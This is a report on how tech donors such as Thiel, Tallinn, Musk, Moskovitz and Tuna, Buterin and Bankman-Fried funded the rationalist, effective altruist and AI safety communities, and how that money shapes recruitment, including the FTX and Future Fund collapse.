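# Wealthy tech donors in the rationalist and AI safety communities, and how their money affects who is recruited

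## The communities, their donors and the concern about recruitment

Since the mid-2000s, a few people who made fortunes in technology have funded much of the rationalist community, a movement that grew around a handful of blogs about better reasoning. They have also funded much of the research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). The best known are Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. Employees of AI companies are now becoming donors too. The money pays for courses, fellowships and jobs as well as research and conferences, so it affects who joins these communities and where they end up working. People disagree about whether it draws talented members toward the funders' own interests.

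### Rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety

The rationalist community formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias (started in 2006), LessWrong (2009) and Slate Star Codex (2013). Its members use probability theory and the psychology of bias to try to think more accurately. Many also came to believe, largely through Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, that an AI much more capable than humans could end humanity. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It later began to focus on that danger, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The community is most concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area.

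Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to choose donations and careers. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Effective altruists treat the choice of a job as a charitable decision, so they often discuss where a bright graduate should work.

In this report, AI safety means research and policy work aimed at preventing severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. A person can do this work without belonging to either movement. It differs from AI ethics, whose researchers focus on discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms from systems already in use.

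The three communities overlap in people, ideas and neighbourhoods. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter on the donors and organisations behind this work, Campos and Schiff trace several of the field's basic concepts to MIRI and to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. One is "alignment", which means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. But the communities differ enough to matter when someone is giving money away. A rationalist need not donate anything, and an effective altruist may care mostly about malaria. According to Forbes India, the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to global health, with $308 million for the Malaria Consortium alone.

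The AI safety field is itself divided. Campos and Schiff describe an older circle around MIRI that regarded alignment as extremely difficult and expected AI to improve in a sudden leap. From about 2015, a newer group with ties to effective altruism gained influence. Its members thought the technical problems were easier to solve, expected gradual progress, and were more willing to work closely with the companies building AI. Part of the field still regards OpenAI and Anthropic as the most safety-minded firms in the industry, while another part blames them for making the danger arrive sooner. A grantmaker who favours one camp is therefore likely to affect which employers newcomers hear praised, even if nobody intends it.

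### How the money reaches a newcomer

A donor gives their own money, and a grantmaker is the person or organisation that decides which applicants receive it. The two are often separate, and there are usually more people between them and the students being recruited.

Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. He and Tuna put their charitable money into a foundation, Good Ventures, which pays out the grants. According to Observer, a separate organisation called Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) researches possible grants and recommends them. Some of the grants go to organisations that run training programmes. Open Philanthropy recommended $244,728 for the 2025 fellowship programme at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, and $219,133 for a research mentorship programme at the Oxford Future Impact Group, which covers AI safety and AI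 policy among other topics. Organisations like these use the grants to offer newcomers support such as a salary, a stipend or a place on a course.

The talent pipeline is the sequence of courses, student groups, fellowships and grants that leads a newcomer to a job in the field. Most professions rely on universities for this, but AI safety at first had no degrees or recognised credentials. Campos and Schiff note that funders had to back individuals and teams without the usual signals of quality. Funders paid for online courses, research forums without formal peer review, and training schemes such as SERI MATS, a non-profit that pairs candidates with experienced mentors. A funder's approval thus partly served as a credential, as a degree does in other fields.

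Donors usually have less control over who is recruited than the word "funder" suggests, but they can still decide which causes have places to offer. Tuna does not usually speak to grantees, Forbes India reports, and staff at universities or non-profits choose the fellows. However, she chairs Coefficient Giving and discusses strategy with its chief executive, Alexander Berger, in a weekly walking meeting.

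Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, sometimes gives money to chosen individuals or organisations who then award grants from it, a practice called regranting. In January 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to pass on to charities as he saw fit, through a programme of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Tallinn reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 philanthropy overview* that about $1.9 million of the $22 million he gave in 2021 went to organisations that regrant. Regranting lets other people choose the final recipients, but the donor still decides who those people are.

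### Who the donors are, and what they have paid

Figures for these donors are hard to compare because some are lifetime totals to a single institute and others are one year's giving to every cause. The most useful first-hand record is MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated on 30 April 2026. It lists 4,813 contributors over the institute's history as a total, and names those who gave $5,000 or more and wished to be recognised. Its totals for recent supporters include matching funds, so they somewhat overstate what each person gave. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview*, a fuller account in his own words, reports $51 million of grants in 2024. He had promised to give each year at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The lowest price in 2024 was $2,100, which made the minimum $42 million. Buterin's largest gift in this field was cryptocurrency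 that he gave in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The $665 million figure for that gift is a valuation of the tokens, not a sum of cash, and comes from *Longtermist Funders*, a machine-compiled wiki page that is a weaker record than the other two.

Pledges should be counted separately from donations, as the newest group of donors shows. All seven co-founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder, which makes the pledge worth about $21 billion. By March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put it at $37.8 billion. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable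 windfall* valued the same pledge at $112 billion. The fivefold increase over ten months came from the rise in the company's valuation, and none of it was money that charities had received.

| Donor | Source of fortune | Main recipients in this field | Paid | Promised, not yet paid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | PayPal, technology investments | Singularity Institute (now MIRI) | $1,627,000 to MIRI from his foundation, all years to April 2026 | – | MIRI |
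| Jaan Tallinn | Skype | Grants through SFF; Future of Life Institute; MIRI | $51 million to all causes in 2024 | – (five-year pledge ended in 2024) | Tallinn |
| Elon Musk | PayPal, Tesla, SpaceX | Future of Life Institute; OpenAI | $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, 2015 | – | Campos and Schiff |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Facebook, Asana | Research groups, training programmes and policy work, through Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | $330 million in grants on AI risk, to 2023 | Up to $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research non-profit, July 2026 | Campos and Schiff (paid); Observer (promised) |
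| Vitalik Buterin | Ethereum | Future of Life Institute; MIRI | Cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, 2021; $5,411,216 to MIRI, all years to April 2026 | – | *Longtermist Funders* (Future of Life Institute); MIRI (MIRI) |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | The cryptocurrency firms FTX and Alameda Research | Grantees of his FTX Future Fund; MIRI | $132,226 to MIRI from Alameda Research, all years to April 2026 | – | MIRI |
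| Employees of AI companies | Shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Largely undecided | Mostly still to come | 80% of the wealth of Anthropic's seven co-founders, $112 billion at the offering price, November 2026 | KSL |

These amounts are not a reliable way to rank the donors. Tallinn's recorded total at MIRI is $1,631,447, almost the same as the Thiel Foundation's, yet he gave about thirty times that much to all his causes in 2024 alone. The figure for Bankman-Fried leaves out his Future Fund entirely. Some large donors have no row because their identities are not public. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* includes two anonymous Ethereum investors among the supporters who have each given at least $500,000. Outsiders cannot check an anonymous donor for a conflict of interest, a position in which someone's private gain could sway a judgement made on behalf of others, whether or not it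 does.

The last row is the most uncertain and could be by far the largest. At the offering price, the co-founders' pledge is worth about twenty times what Moskovitz and Tuna have given to all causes. But the founders can revoke it, according to a Swedish report, Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, and the shares fell below the offering price within a week of their first day of trading. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. OpenAI's employees also faced a long wait. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity* reported complaints from employees who wanted to give shares through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that let a donor take the tax deduction at once and choose the charities later. OpenAI opened a window for such gifts only in November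 2025, about 18 months late according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025).

That delay caused friction partly because companies now use charitable giving to recruit. Anthropic has offered to match its employees' gifts of shares, and Storyboard18 describes such schemes as an important tool in the competition for AI specialists. For an effective altruist choosing between two job offers, a matched donation may matter as much as a higher salary.

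### The concern, and three kinds of interest

The concern is that wealthy funders may recruit the most talented members of these communities to serve the funders' own interests. "Interests" can mean at least three things here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Donors can gain financially from recruitment. Tallinn put about $60 million into Anthropic. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, a Czech report on the share sale, gives Forbes's estimate that he now owns 1.15% of the company, a stake worth $15.6 billion at the offering price. Anyone with such a stake profits slightly when an able researcher takes a job there. A single hire has so little effect on a company of that size that a donor would be unlikely to fund a fellowship for the sake of the share price, but a large stake could influence a donor's general view of which employers are good for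 the world. Moskovitz and Tuna seem to have recognised the problem. They moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, into a non-profit vehicle early that year, and Tuna told Forbes India that one purpose was to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

Funders' interests can also be political or ideological. A funder may want particular laws, or particular people in office, and need staff to bring that about. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favour safety rules for AI. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) compared that with the $125 million that Leading the Future, a rival group with billionaire backers, planned to spend in 2026 on candidates who want lighter regulation. Such spending creates jobs on both sides for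 people who share the funders' views, whether or not any donor profits.

Or a donor may believe in a cause and want good people working on it. Tallinn's belief came from the movement, when Yudkowsky persuaded him during a four-hour conversation in an airport restaurant in 2009. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," Tallinn said of his investments in AI companies, in an interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. There is some reason to believe him. People familiar with his Anthropic investment told CNBC that he had not expected it to be profitable, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. In 2023 he backed a public call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and said he was disappointed in Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded for not signing it. This suggests that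 the value of his shares was not his first concern. He still holds them, though, so he also has a financial interest.

Donors' sincerity does not remove the concern about recruitment, because a sincere donor can still be wrong about strategy and send a generation of recruits in the wrong direction. The mistake may not come to light, since nobody can rerun history to see whether another strategy would have better reduced the risk of human extinction. Open Philanthropy's grant of $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 is the standard example. Critics within the field say the money helped OpenAI grow and so sped up the technology they fear. Campos and Schiff also record the reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have helped get safety concerns heard there. The two sides disagree about what would have happened without the grant. The same question arises for everyone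 whom donor money is supposed to have steered, since some of them would have taken the same job anyway.

### Five ways money can act on recruitment

A donor can affect who is recruited by quite different means, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

1. A donor can hire members into a business of his own, as Bankman-Fried did when he staffed Alameda Research partly with effective altruists.
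2. Donors can pay for training and career routes, as with the Chicago fellowship.
3. A donor can own shares in a company that hires from the community. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, Transformer found.
4. Donors can pay for posts in government and journalism. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer itself, a fact that the publication disclosed in its article on Anthropic's donors.
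5. A donor can stop paying, by choice or through ruin. Bankman-Fried's firms collapsed in November 2022, and people who had built their plans on his grants had to look for other money or other work.

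## What Peter Thiel and Elon Musk gained from early support

A donor can benefit from a community without hiring any of its members. Support can give the donor access, meaning introductions, early information and acquaintance with able people, even if the donor has no control over who gets a job or what people work on.

A charity can limit a donor's control by keeping its board independent or refusing gifts with conditions. Neither step does much to limit his access, which comes mostly from ordinary courtesy. Staff answer his calls, invite him to the conference he helped pay for, and mention him to friends who need an investor. All of them may benefit. The effect on recruitment is slow and indirect. If one rich man hears about new companies first, his preferences help determine which of them survive to hire people.

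### Thiel and the Singularity Institute

Peter Thiel began by matching other people's gifts to the Singularity Institute, up to $100,000, in a drive that ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology. He joined the institute's Board of Advisors six days before the drive ended. The seat gave him a reason to talk to the staff but no vote on hiring. In May 2007 he put up half of the $400,000 in matching funds for another drive, according to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a weak source.

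MIRI credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 in donations. Live Forever Club's August 2019 page lists the same amount. The site probably copied it from MIRI, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure, but the match suggests that the total has not changed since at least 2019. MIRI now lists the foundation as a past contributor, meaning it gave less than $500 in the last five years. Thiel may have given slightly more than the recorded total, since he set up the foundation only in 2006 and could have made his first gifts in his own name.

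This was a small expense for Thiel. *Peter Thiel disagrees with you* (Parloff, 2014), a profile in Fortune, put the foundation's giving at $13 million to $15 million a year. At that rate, its total giving to the institute equals about six weeks of donations.

Some of Thiel's support went to the Singularity Summits, seven annual conferences that the institute ran from 2006 to 2012 on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. Thiel helped pay for the first, held at Stanford University in May 2006. The San Francisco Chronicle described it as a coming-out party for transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. Thiel took part in that Summit and in the 2011 Summit in New York.

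Thiel also hosted the party that opened the second Summit in September 2007. A reporter, who interviewed him between sessions for Reason's *Technology Is at the Center*, found perhaps 100 people from the technology world at his San Francisco townhouse. Someone in Thiel's position did not need to ask the institute for introductions, because many of the people worth meeting already came to his house.

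### DeepMind, and the talks before OpenAI

The most important introduction came in 2010, when Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of a new company called DeepMind. Thiel became its first investor. Campos and Schiff report both facts, citing the journalist Cade Metz. Keach Hagey, a journalist who wrote a biography of Sam Altman, also credits Yudkowsky with connecting the company to Thiel. Because two reporters describe the introduction, it is the best-documented benefit that any early donor drew from this community. According to LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel at the institute's annual conference. LittleSis cites no source for this, but the date fits, since the 2010 Summit took place in San Francisco that August.

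Thiel benefited considerably from a charity to which he had given fairly modest sums. Through it, he got an early stake in DeepMind, which became one of the leaders of the AI industry. Campos and Schiff call DeepMind the first AI company with the stated mission of building artificial general intelligence, an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. Google later bought the company, which went on to employ many AI safety researchers.

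None of these accounts claims that Thiel supported the institute in order to find investments, and the timing suggests otherwise, since he started giving more than four years before he met DeepMind's founders. In 2007 he told Reason that he gave to causes that markets would not pay for, with horizons of 20 to 40 years. The investment looks like a by-product of his giving, but it can still change who works where. Without that meeting, DeepMind's founders might have had a harder start, or they might have found another backer within a month.

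The link from DeepMind to OpenAI is weaker. Hagey writes in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Thiel talked with Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, about DeepMind's progress, and that these conversations contributed to the idea of OpenAI. Hagey also traces Altman's interest in "hard tech", a category that included AI, to Thiel's complaint that technology had stagnated.

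A reporter can ask Thiel and Altman whether they talked, but the claim that their talk helped produce OpenAI is a biographer's inference about what moved Altman, and the talk could have mattered a little or a lot. The title makes a stronger claim, that Thiel and Yudkowsky "launched" the AI revolution. For that to be true, DeepMind would have had to fail or fall far behind without Thiel's money, and Altman would have had to overlook its progress without Thiel's reports. The second condition is hard to believe, because Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 was widely reported. Thiel plausibly had information before the public did, and a friend to share it with.

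Jaan Tallinn made similar acquaintances through his early interest. In 2011 he corresponded about the Singularity Institute with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei joined their first phone call, according to Timelines Wiki. Ten years later Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Tallinn became an investor. One phone call hardly explains an investment of that size, but it shows that a donor at that time needed to know only a few people to know most of those who mattered later.

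### Whether Thiel recruited from these circles

There are few documented cases, and in most of them Thiel funded a project that someone else had started. The clearest is MetaMed, a company that sold personalised medical research to wealthy clients. Michael Vassar, president of the Singularity Institute since 2009, left in 2012 to co-found it. Tallinn was involved, and Thiel, one of the institute's main donors, put in $500,000, nearly a third as much as his foundation gave the institute over its whole history. Supporters saw the company as a test of whether rationalist methods would work in medicine, which suggests that the plan came from the movement, but Thiel still helped to pay a leading member to work on something other than AI safety.

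*Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a post on LessWrong, lists several other ties. Thiel spoke at the first effective altruism summit in 2013. For many years he funded Leverage Research, a group close to the early movement. His Thiel Fellows have included "a number of people who are around the LessWrong scene". The post doesn't name or count them, so it is evidence of overlap but not of recruitment.

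The fellowship, launched in late 2010 as "20 Under 20", offered 20 people a year $100,000 each to leave education and start a company. Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard, called it the most misdirected philanthropy of the decade. The investor Marc Andreessen told Parloff that it was only 20 young people a year and that he would worry when it was 20,000. The fellowship lets Thiel meet ambitious teenagers early and gives him a first look at their companies, though it would be an odd way to recruit for his own firms, since it pays people to work for themselves. Vitalik Buterin, a 2014 fellow, spent the fellowship building Ethereum and later gave MIRI more than three times as much as Thiel did.

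Selection could also explain the overlap with LessWrong. The fellowship and the rationalist blogs both appeal to clever young people who distrust credentials, so they would have attracted some of the same people even if Thiel had never heard of Yudkowsky.

For his own companies, Thiel is known to have recruited from networks other than the rationalists. He and his co-founder Max Levchin built PayPal's team from people whom at least one of them knew very well. David Sacks, the chief operating officer, had edited the Stanford Review, a student newspaper that Thiel co-founded in 1987. Andrew Granato has identified around 300 people from the Review's network who worked for, or took investment from, Thiel or his protégé Joe Lonsdale. No comparable count exists for the rationalists. None of the accounts above names anyone from the institute's circle whom Thiel's data-analysis company Palantir or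 his venture firm Founders Fund hired, but none was an attempt to find such people. The available evidence therefore neither shows nor rules out that Thiel recruited heavily among rationalists.

Andreessen, by contrast, says that Thiel has made provocative statements in talks, books and mottos since his days at the Review and waited for capable people to respond, and has seldom gone looking for them. Blake Masters's career fits this account well. As a law student, Masters posted his notes on Thiel's 2012 Stanford course without permission, and they drew about 2.4 million page views. Thiel told him to go ahead, made him co-author of the book based on the course, and led a $2 million investment in his start-up.

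Thiel's charity may have worked in the same way. He told Parloff that he picked gifts that would do some good and also draw attention to wider issues. By donating in 2006 to an institute that proposed to build a friendly superintelligence, he showed people what sort of ideas he would listen to. If Andreessen is right, Thiel would have gained little from controlling the institute, because the people he wanted would come to him.

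Meanwhile, the institute was recruiting for itself. In 2003 Yudkowsky was planning a book on rationality, partly to attract talent. The institute started a summer internship programme in 2008 and a Visiting Fellows Program in 2009. Fellows came for several weeks, and the fellowship became a main source of new researchers. Many fellows had first come across the institute through LessWrong. Thiel was one of the institute's most important donors in those years, so his money probably did more to bring people to Yudkowsky's project than to any of Thiel's own.

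### What Thiel thought he was paying for

By his own account, Thiel did not get the institute he wanted. *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), a blog post, transcribes part of his talk to the Oxford Union, a student debating society. In it he said he had believed he was funding an institute that wanted technology to advance faster, with a little care along the way. By 2015 he had reconnected with many of the people, and they no longer seemed to him to be pushing AI as hard. He compared the scene to an escapist camp at Burning Man, the desert festival, and said that it had gone from transhumanist to Luddite. His suspicion was confirmed in April 2022, when Yudkowsky published an essay announcing a strategy of "death with dignity", saying that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem.

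Writing from the time supports part of this memory. Until 2006 the institute's official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and its 2007 wording still included developing one. Thiel told Reason that year that the best course was to "hit the accelerator really hard". He feared that if free countries held back, worse people would build the technology first. Given those views, he had some reason to see the institute as an ally.

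But the institute's caution about AI was also public. Campos and Schiff date its turn toward the dangers of AI to 2005, the year Thiel's first matching drive began. In its introduction to the 2007 interview, Reason described the institute's chief goal as making sure that AI would be friendly to humans. Thiel said then that people had to choose which technologies to foster and which to treat more carefully. He seems to have underestimated how far the emphasis would shift. By 2013, building an AI had dropped to the last item in the mission statement, to be done only "as necessary".

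Thiel's disappointment later turned into hostility. In a 2024 podcast that the LessWrong post transcribes, he said that he disliked both effective altruists and Luddites but thought they were winning the arguments. In a September 2025 lecture, he described the modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reported from recordings that his examples were "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains his reasoning. Thiel expects the Antichrist to promise peace and safety but produce a stagnant world state, and he regards AI as the only promising way out of stagnation. People who want to halt AI in the name of safety therefore closely match his description.

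Thiel's money gave him no veto over any of this. He stopped giving, but other donors more than replaced him. Open Philanthropy alone has given MIRI $15.9 million, almost ten times his total. Hagey concludes that Thiel's support inadvertently helped apocalyptic ideas about AI to spread. If so, he made a valuable investment through people whose later work he helped pay for and came to see as a menace.

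Thiel's case counts against the simplest concern about donors, that whoever pays decides what the community wants. But it is only one case, and Thiel was an inattentive donor who had largely withdrawn from the community by the mid-2010s. A funder who stayed, read the research plans and renewed the grant each year might have had far more influence.

### Musk's gift to researchers and his part in OpenAI

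Elon Musk funded AI safety in two ways within a single year, with different effects on where people worked. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which had just held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico with MIRI's help. The institute used the money for research grants and invited outside researchers to apply. In July it announced about $7 million for 37 teams, part of it from Open Philanthropy. The winners stayed at their universities and non-profits. MIRI was one of the winners, and its donor list shows $412,252 from the Future of Life Institute over the years, some of which may have come from other donors.

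A grant of this kind gives the donor very little control over the researchers it funds. Musk did not employ them, and once the money ran out they could work for whomever they liked. He may have gained some standing in the field and some acquaintances. The case that the gift helped him recruit is weaker. When OpenAI started in December 2015, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google, and its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, came from the payments company Stripe. Neither had come through the grants programme.

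OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. The 2015 grants mostly paid for more safety research from people in their existing jobs, whereas OpenAI hired researchers away from other jobs and gave them a new agenda. As co-chair, Musk had a share of control over hiring and research until he left the board in 2018. Thiel never had that kind of control at the Singularity Institute.

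OpenAI's founders announced in 2015 that their backers, including Thiel, had committed $1 billion, and that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The LessWrong post calls Thiel a founding investor, but he was a donor, because OpenAI was then a non-profit with no shares to sell.

OpenAI received much less than the $1 billion announced. In a March 2024 post, it reported that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, a total of roughly $135 million, or about 13.5% of the announced sum. The money from other donors may include $30 million that Open Philanthropy granted in 2017, which was not part of the founding pledge. If it does, the original backers paid closer to 10%. OpenAI published these numbers during a legal dispute with Musk and had a motive to make his contribution look small, but his own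 complaint claimed a similar amount, a little over $44 million.

The pledge may have helped with recruitment even though most of it went unpaid. Emails that OpenAI released with the same post show that Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk urged them to announce a much larger figure so that the laboratory would not sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and he offered to cover whatever other backers did not provide. An engineer deciding in late 2015 whether to leave Google for the new non-profit had to judge whether it would still exist in three years, and the billion-dollar pledge was the main evidence that it would.

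## Hiring from the movement into a donor's own business

A donor who hires for his own company from the community he funds can profit from every good recruit. OpenAI's hires did not make Musk richer, because it was a non-profit when he helped to run it. The best-known case of a donor hiring for his own business is Sam Bankman-Fried, who recruited almost all of the first employees of Alameda Research, his cryptocurrency trading firm, from effective altruism. They had a moral reason to apply, because leading effective altruists had argued for years that a well-paid job in finance could do more good than a job at a charity.

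### Earning to give

Effective altruists call this career path earning to give: taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), made the case for it in a February 2013 Quartz article, *To save the world, don’t get a job at a charity*. He thought it better for people who wanted to make a difference to earn a lot and give a good part of it to the most cost-effective charities, though he had once assumed they should work for charities.

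As WNYC's *Want to Give Back?* (2013) summarised MacAskill's argument, someone who gives away half of a high salary in finance can pay for two full-time charity workers and still have plenty to live on. MacAskill also asked who would otherwise have had the job. Applicants for the same charity post would do similar work, so the person hired adds only the difference between their work and the runner-up's. The runner-up for a trading job would probably not give away half the pay, so an altruist who takes the job adds nearly the whole donation.

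On this argument, a firm that does no good itself can still be a good place to work if it pays well. *Join Wall Street. Save the World* (Matthews, 2013) described Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old MIT computer science graduate who wrote software for a high-frequency trading firm to earn as much as he could. A critic worried that people like Trigg were turning themselves into a means to an end. 80,000 Hours, MacAskill's careers charity, replied that if Trigg quit and stopped donating, hundreds of people would die of malaria. An employee who believes that has a strong reason to keep a well-paid job, whatever they think of the employer.

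GiveWell wrote in *Our take on “earning to give”* that it was much harder to give general advice about careers than about donations, because talents, unlike dollars, differ from person to person. MacAskill himself wrote, in a passage that Philanthropy Daily quotes, that earning to give was not right for everyone, though he thought most people should at least consider it.

### The founding of Alameda Research

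MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at MIT, in 2013, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. MacAskill persuaded him to take a high-paying finance job and give the money away. Bankman-Fried went to work for Jane Street Capital, a trading firm that uses mathematical models to decide what to buy and sell. In the autumn of 2017 he launched Alameda with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA.

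The founders presented Alameda to recruits as a project of the movement. "Almost everyone who came on in those early days was an EA," Naia Bouscal, one of its software engineers, told TIME. The founders planned to donate half the profits to effective altruist causes, and many executives planned to donate most of their salaries. This made Alameda a more attractive version of Trigg's job, because its staff expected much of the firm's profit to go to causes they believed in, while the owners of Trigg's employer could spend their profits on anything they liked.

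At this stage the movement's donors were funding Bankman-Fried. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million in Alameda, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million worth of ether. People familiar with the deals told TIME that without these donors Alameda would have needed months to raise anything close to that amount, and would never have had such favourable terms. Bankman-Fried recruited his first staff as a fellow effective altruist with a plan, before he had made the fortune that he later gave away, so his donations cannot explain why they came.

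### The departures of 2018 and the warnings

The trouble started within months. Some of Alameda's managers tried to bring in ordinary financial controls, and one of them told TIME that they kept finding dangerous shortcuts, many of which Bankman-Fried had concealed. Bouscal said the firm did not know how much money it had and could not account for all its trades. Ownership was also in dispute. Early executives believed they had an agreement that left Bankman-Fried with 40% of the firm, but two people told TIME that he had registered himself as the sole owner.

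In early April 2018, four executives called him into a conference room at the firm's new Berkeley offices. They offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive, and threatened to leave if he refused. In a document they had prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence and of failing to tell investors about poor performance. They also wrote that the team did not trust him to meet investors alone. He refused the next day. The four left, along with roughly half of the firm's 30 employees. Mac Aulay also had to leave the United States because her visa depended on her job.

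Four people told TIME that Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three of the movement's leaders: MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. The concerns included Bankman-Fried's honesty, his control of the company and his relationships with subordinates. Bouscal recalled that MacAskill took Bankman-Fried's side. She based this on a phone call between Mac Aulay and MacAskill, and she is a close friend and former partner of Mac Aulay, so she is not a neutral source. MacAskill declined to answer TIME's detailed questions while an independent investigation was under way.

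The concerns also reached CEA, where Bankman-Fried sat on the board of the American subsidiary. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) reported, citing one unnamed person, that the trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices in 2018 and took no action. Bankman-Fried left the board in 2019, and CEA has not explained why. One person told TIME that CEA carried out an internal investigation around that time and that MacAskill conducted part of it.

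### FTX and the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried moved to Hong Kong and rebuilt Alameda with a small group of close allies, including Caroline Ellison, who later became its chief executive. In the spring of 2019 he started FTX, an exchange where customers could deposit money and trade cryptocurrencies. FTX made him one of the richest people in the industry. Fortune (2022) reported that he was worth more than $22 billion at one point. He promised to give all of his wealth away over time.

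Of Bankman-Fried's giving, the FTX Future Fund, which started in February 2022 under Beckstead, did the most for recruitment. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* reported at the launch that the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By that summer it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its own count, including about $20 million for work on AI. TIME puts the total at more than $160 million in under nine months. Organisations connected to MacAskill received about $33 million, including $13.9 million for CEA. FTX separately invested $500 million in Anthropic.

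*The Future Fund's Regranting Program* describes a large experiment in which the FTX Future Fund invited 21 people to recommend grants. Each had a personal budget, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, that would expire after six months. These regrantors found their own projects, and the fund's staff checked each proposal mainly for conflicts of interest and possible harm. The fund paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants. It asked them to look for talented people and help those people get started, and it was less willing to approve money for organisations that effective altruists already supported.

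By June 2022 the programme had grown to more than 100 regrantors, who had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Of these, 110 were for less than $50,000, which might pay for a few months of study or a first attempt at research. A person with no reputation could thus get a start through one acquaintance. But the fund did not publish the list of regrantors, so newcomers could not easily tell which acquaintances had money to give. This protected regrantors from too many requests, and probably favoured people who already knew many effective altruists.

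The regranting programme funded people to work on their own projects, not for FTX, and regrantors chose them without consulting Bankman-Fried on each one. But paying for all of it raised his standing in the movement, which made him more persuasive as an employer and gave other people more to lose by criticising him.

### The collapse and the grantees

FTX collapsed in November 2022 with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues signed a letter expressing alarm about the legitimacy of the business that had funded them, as did MacAskill, an unpaid adviser to the fund. The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior* quotes a passage in which they wrote that they could no longer process grants. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future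 Fund have quit*, reports that they were also "devastated" about the many grants they had already committed.

Grantees who were waiting for money had to find it elsewhere, and Open Philanthropy was by far the largest source left in the field. Fortune reported that recipients both inside and outside effective altruism were rushing to cover gaps in their budgets. The investigative newsroom ProPublica, for example, had a $5 million grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation.

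The other problem was that grantees might have to return money they had already spent. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate try to recover some payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy, on the ground that the money should have gone to creditors. The estate can do this even if the grantee didn't know of any fraud. Robert Cleary, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to examine the case, described how the estate used this power. In *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024), he found that FTX had promised to fund its foundation with 1% of its fee revenue, but had actually transferred money from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customer and company money.

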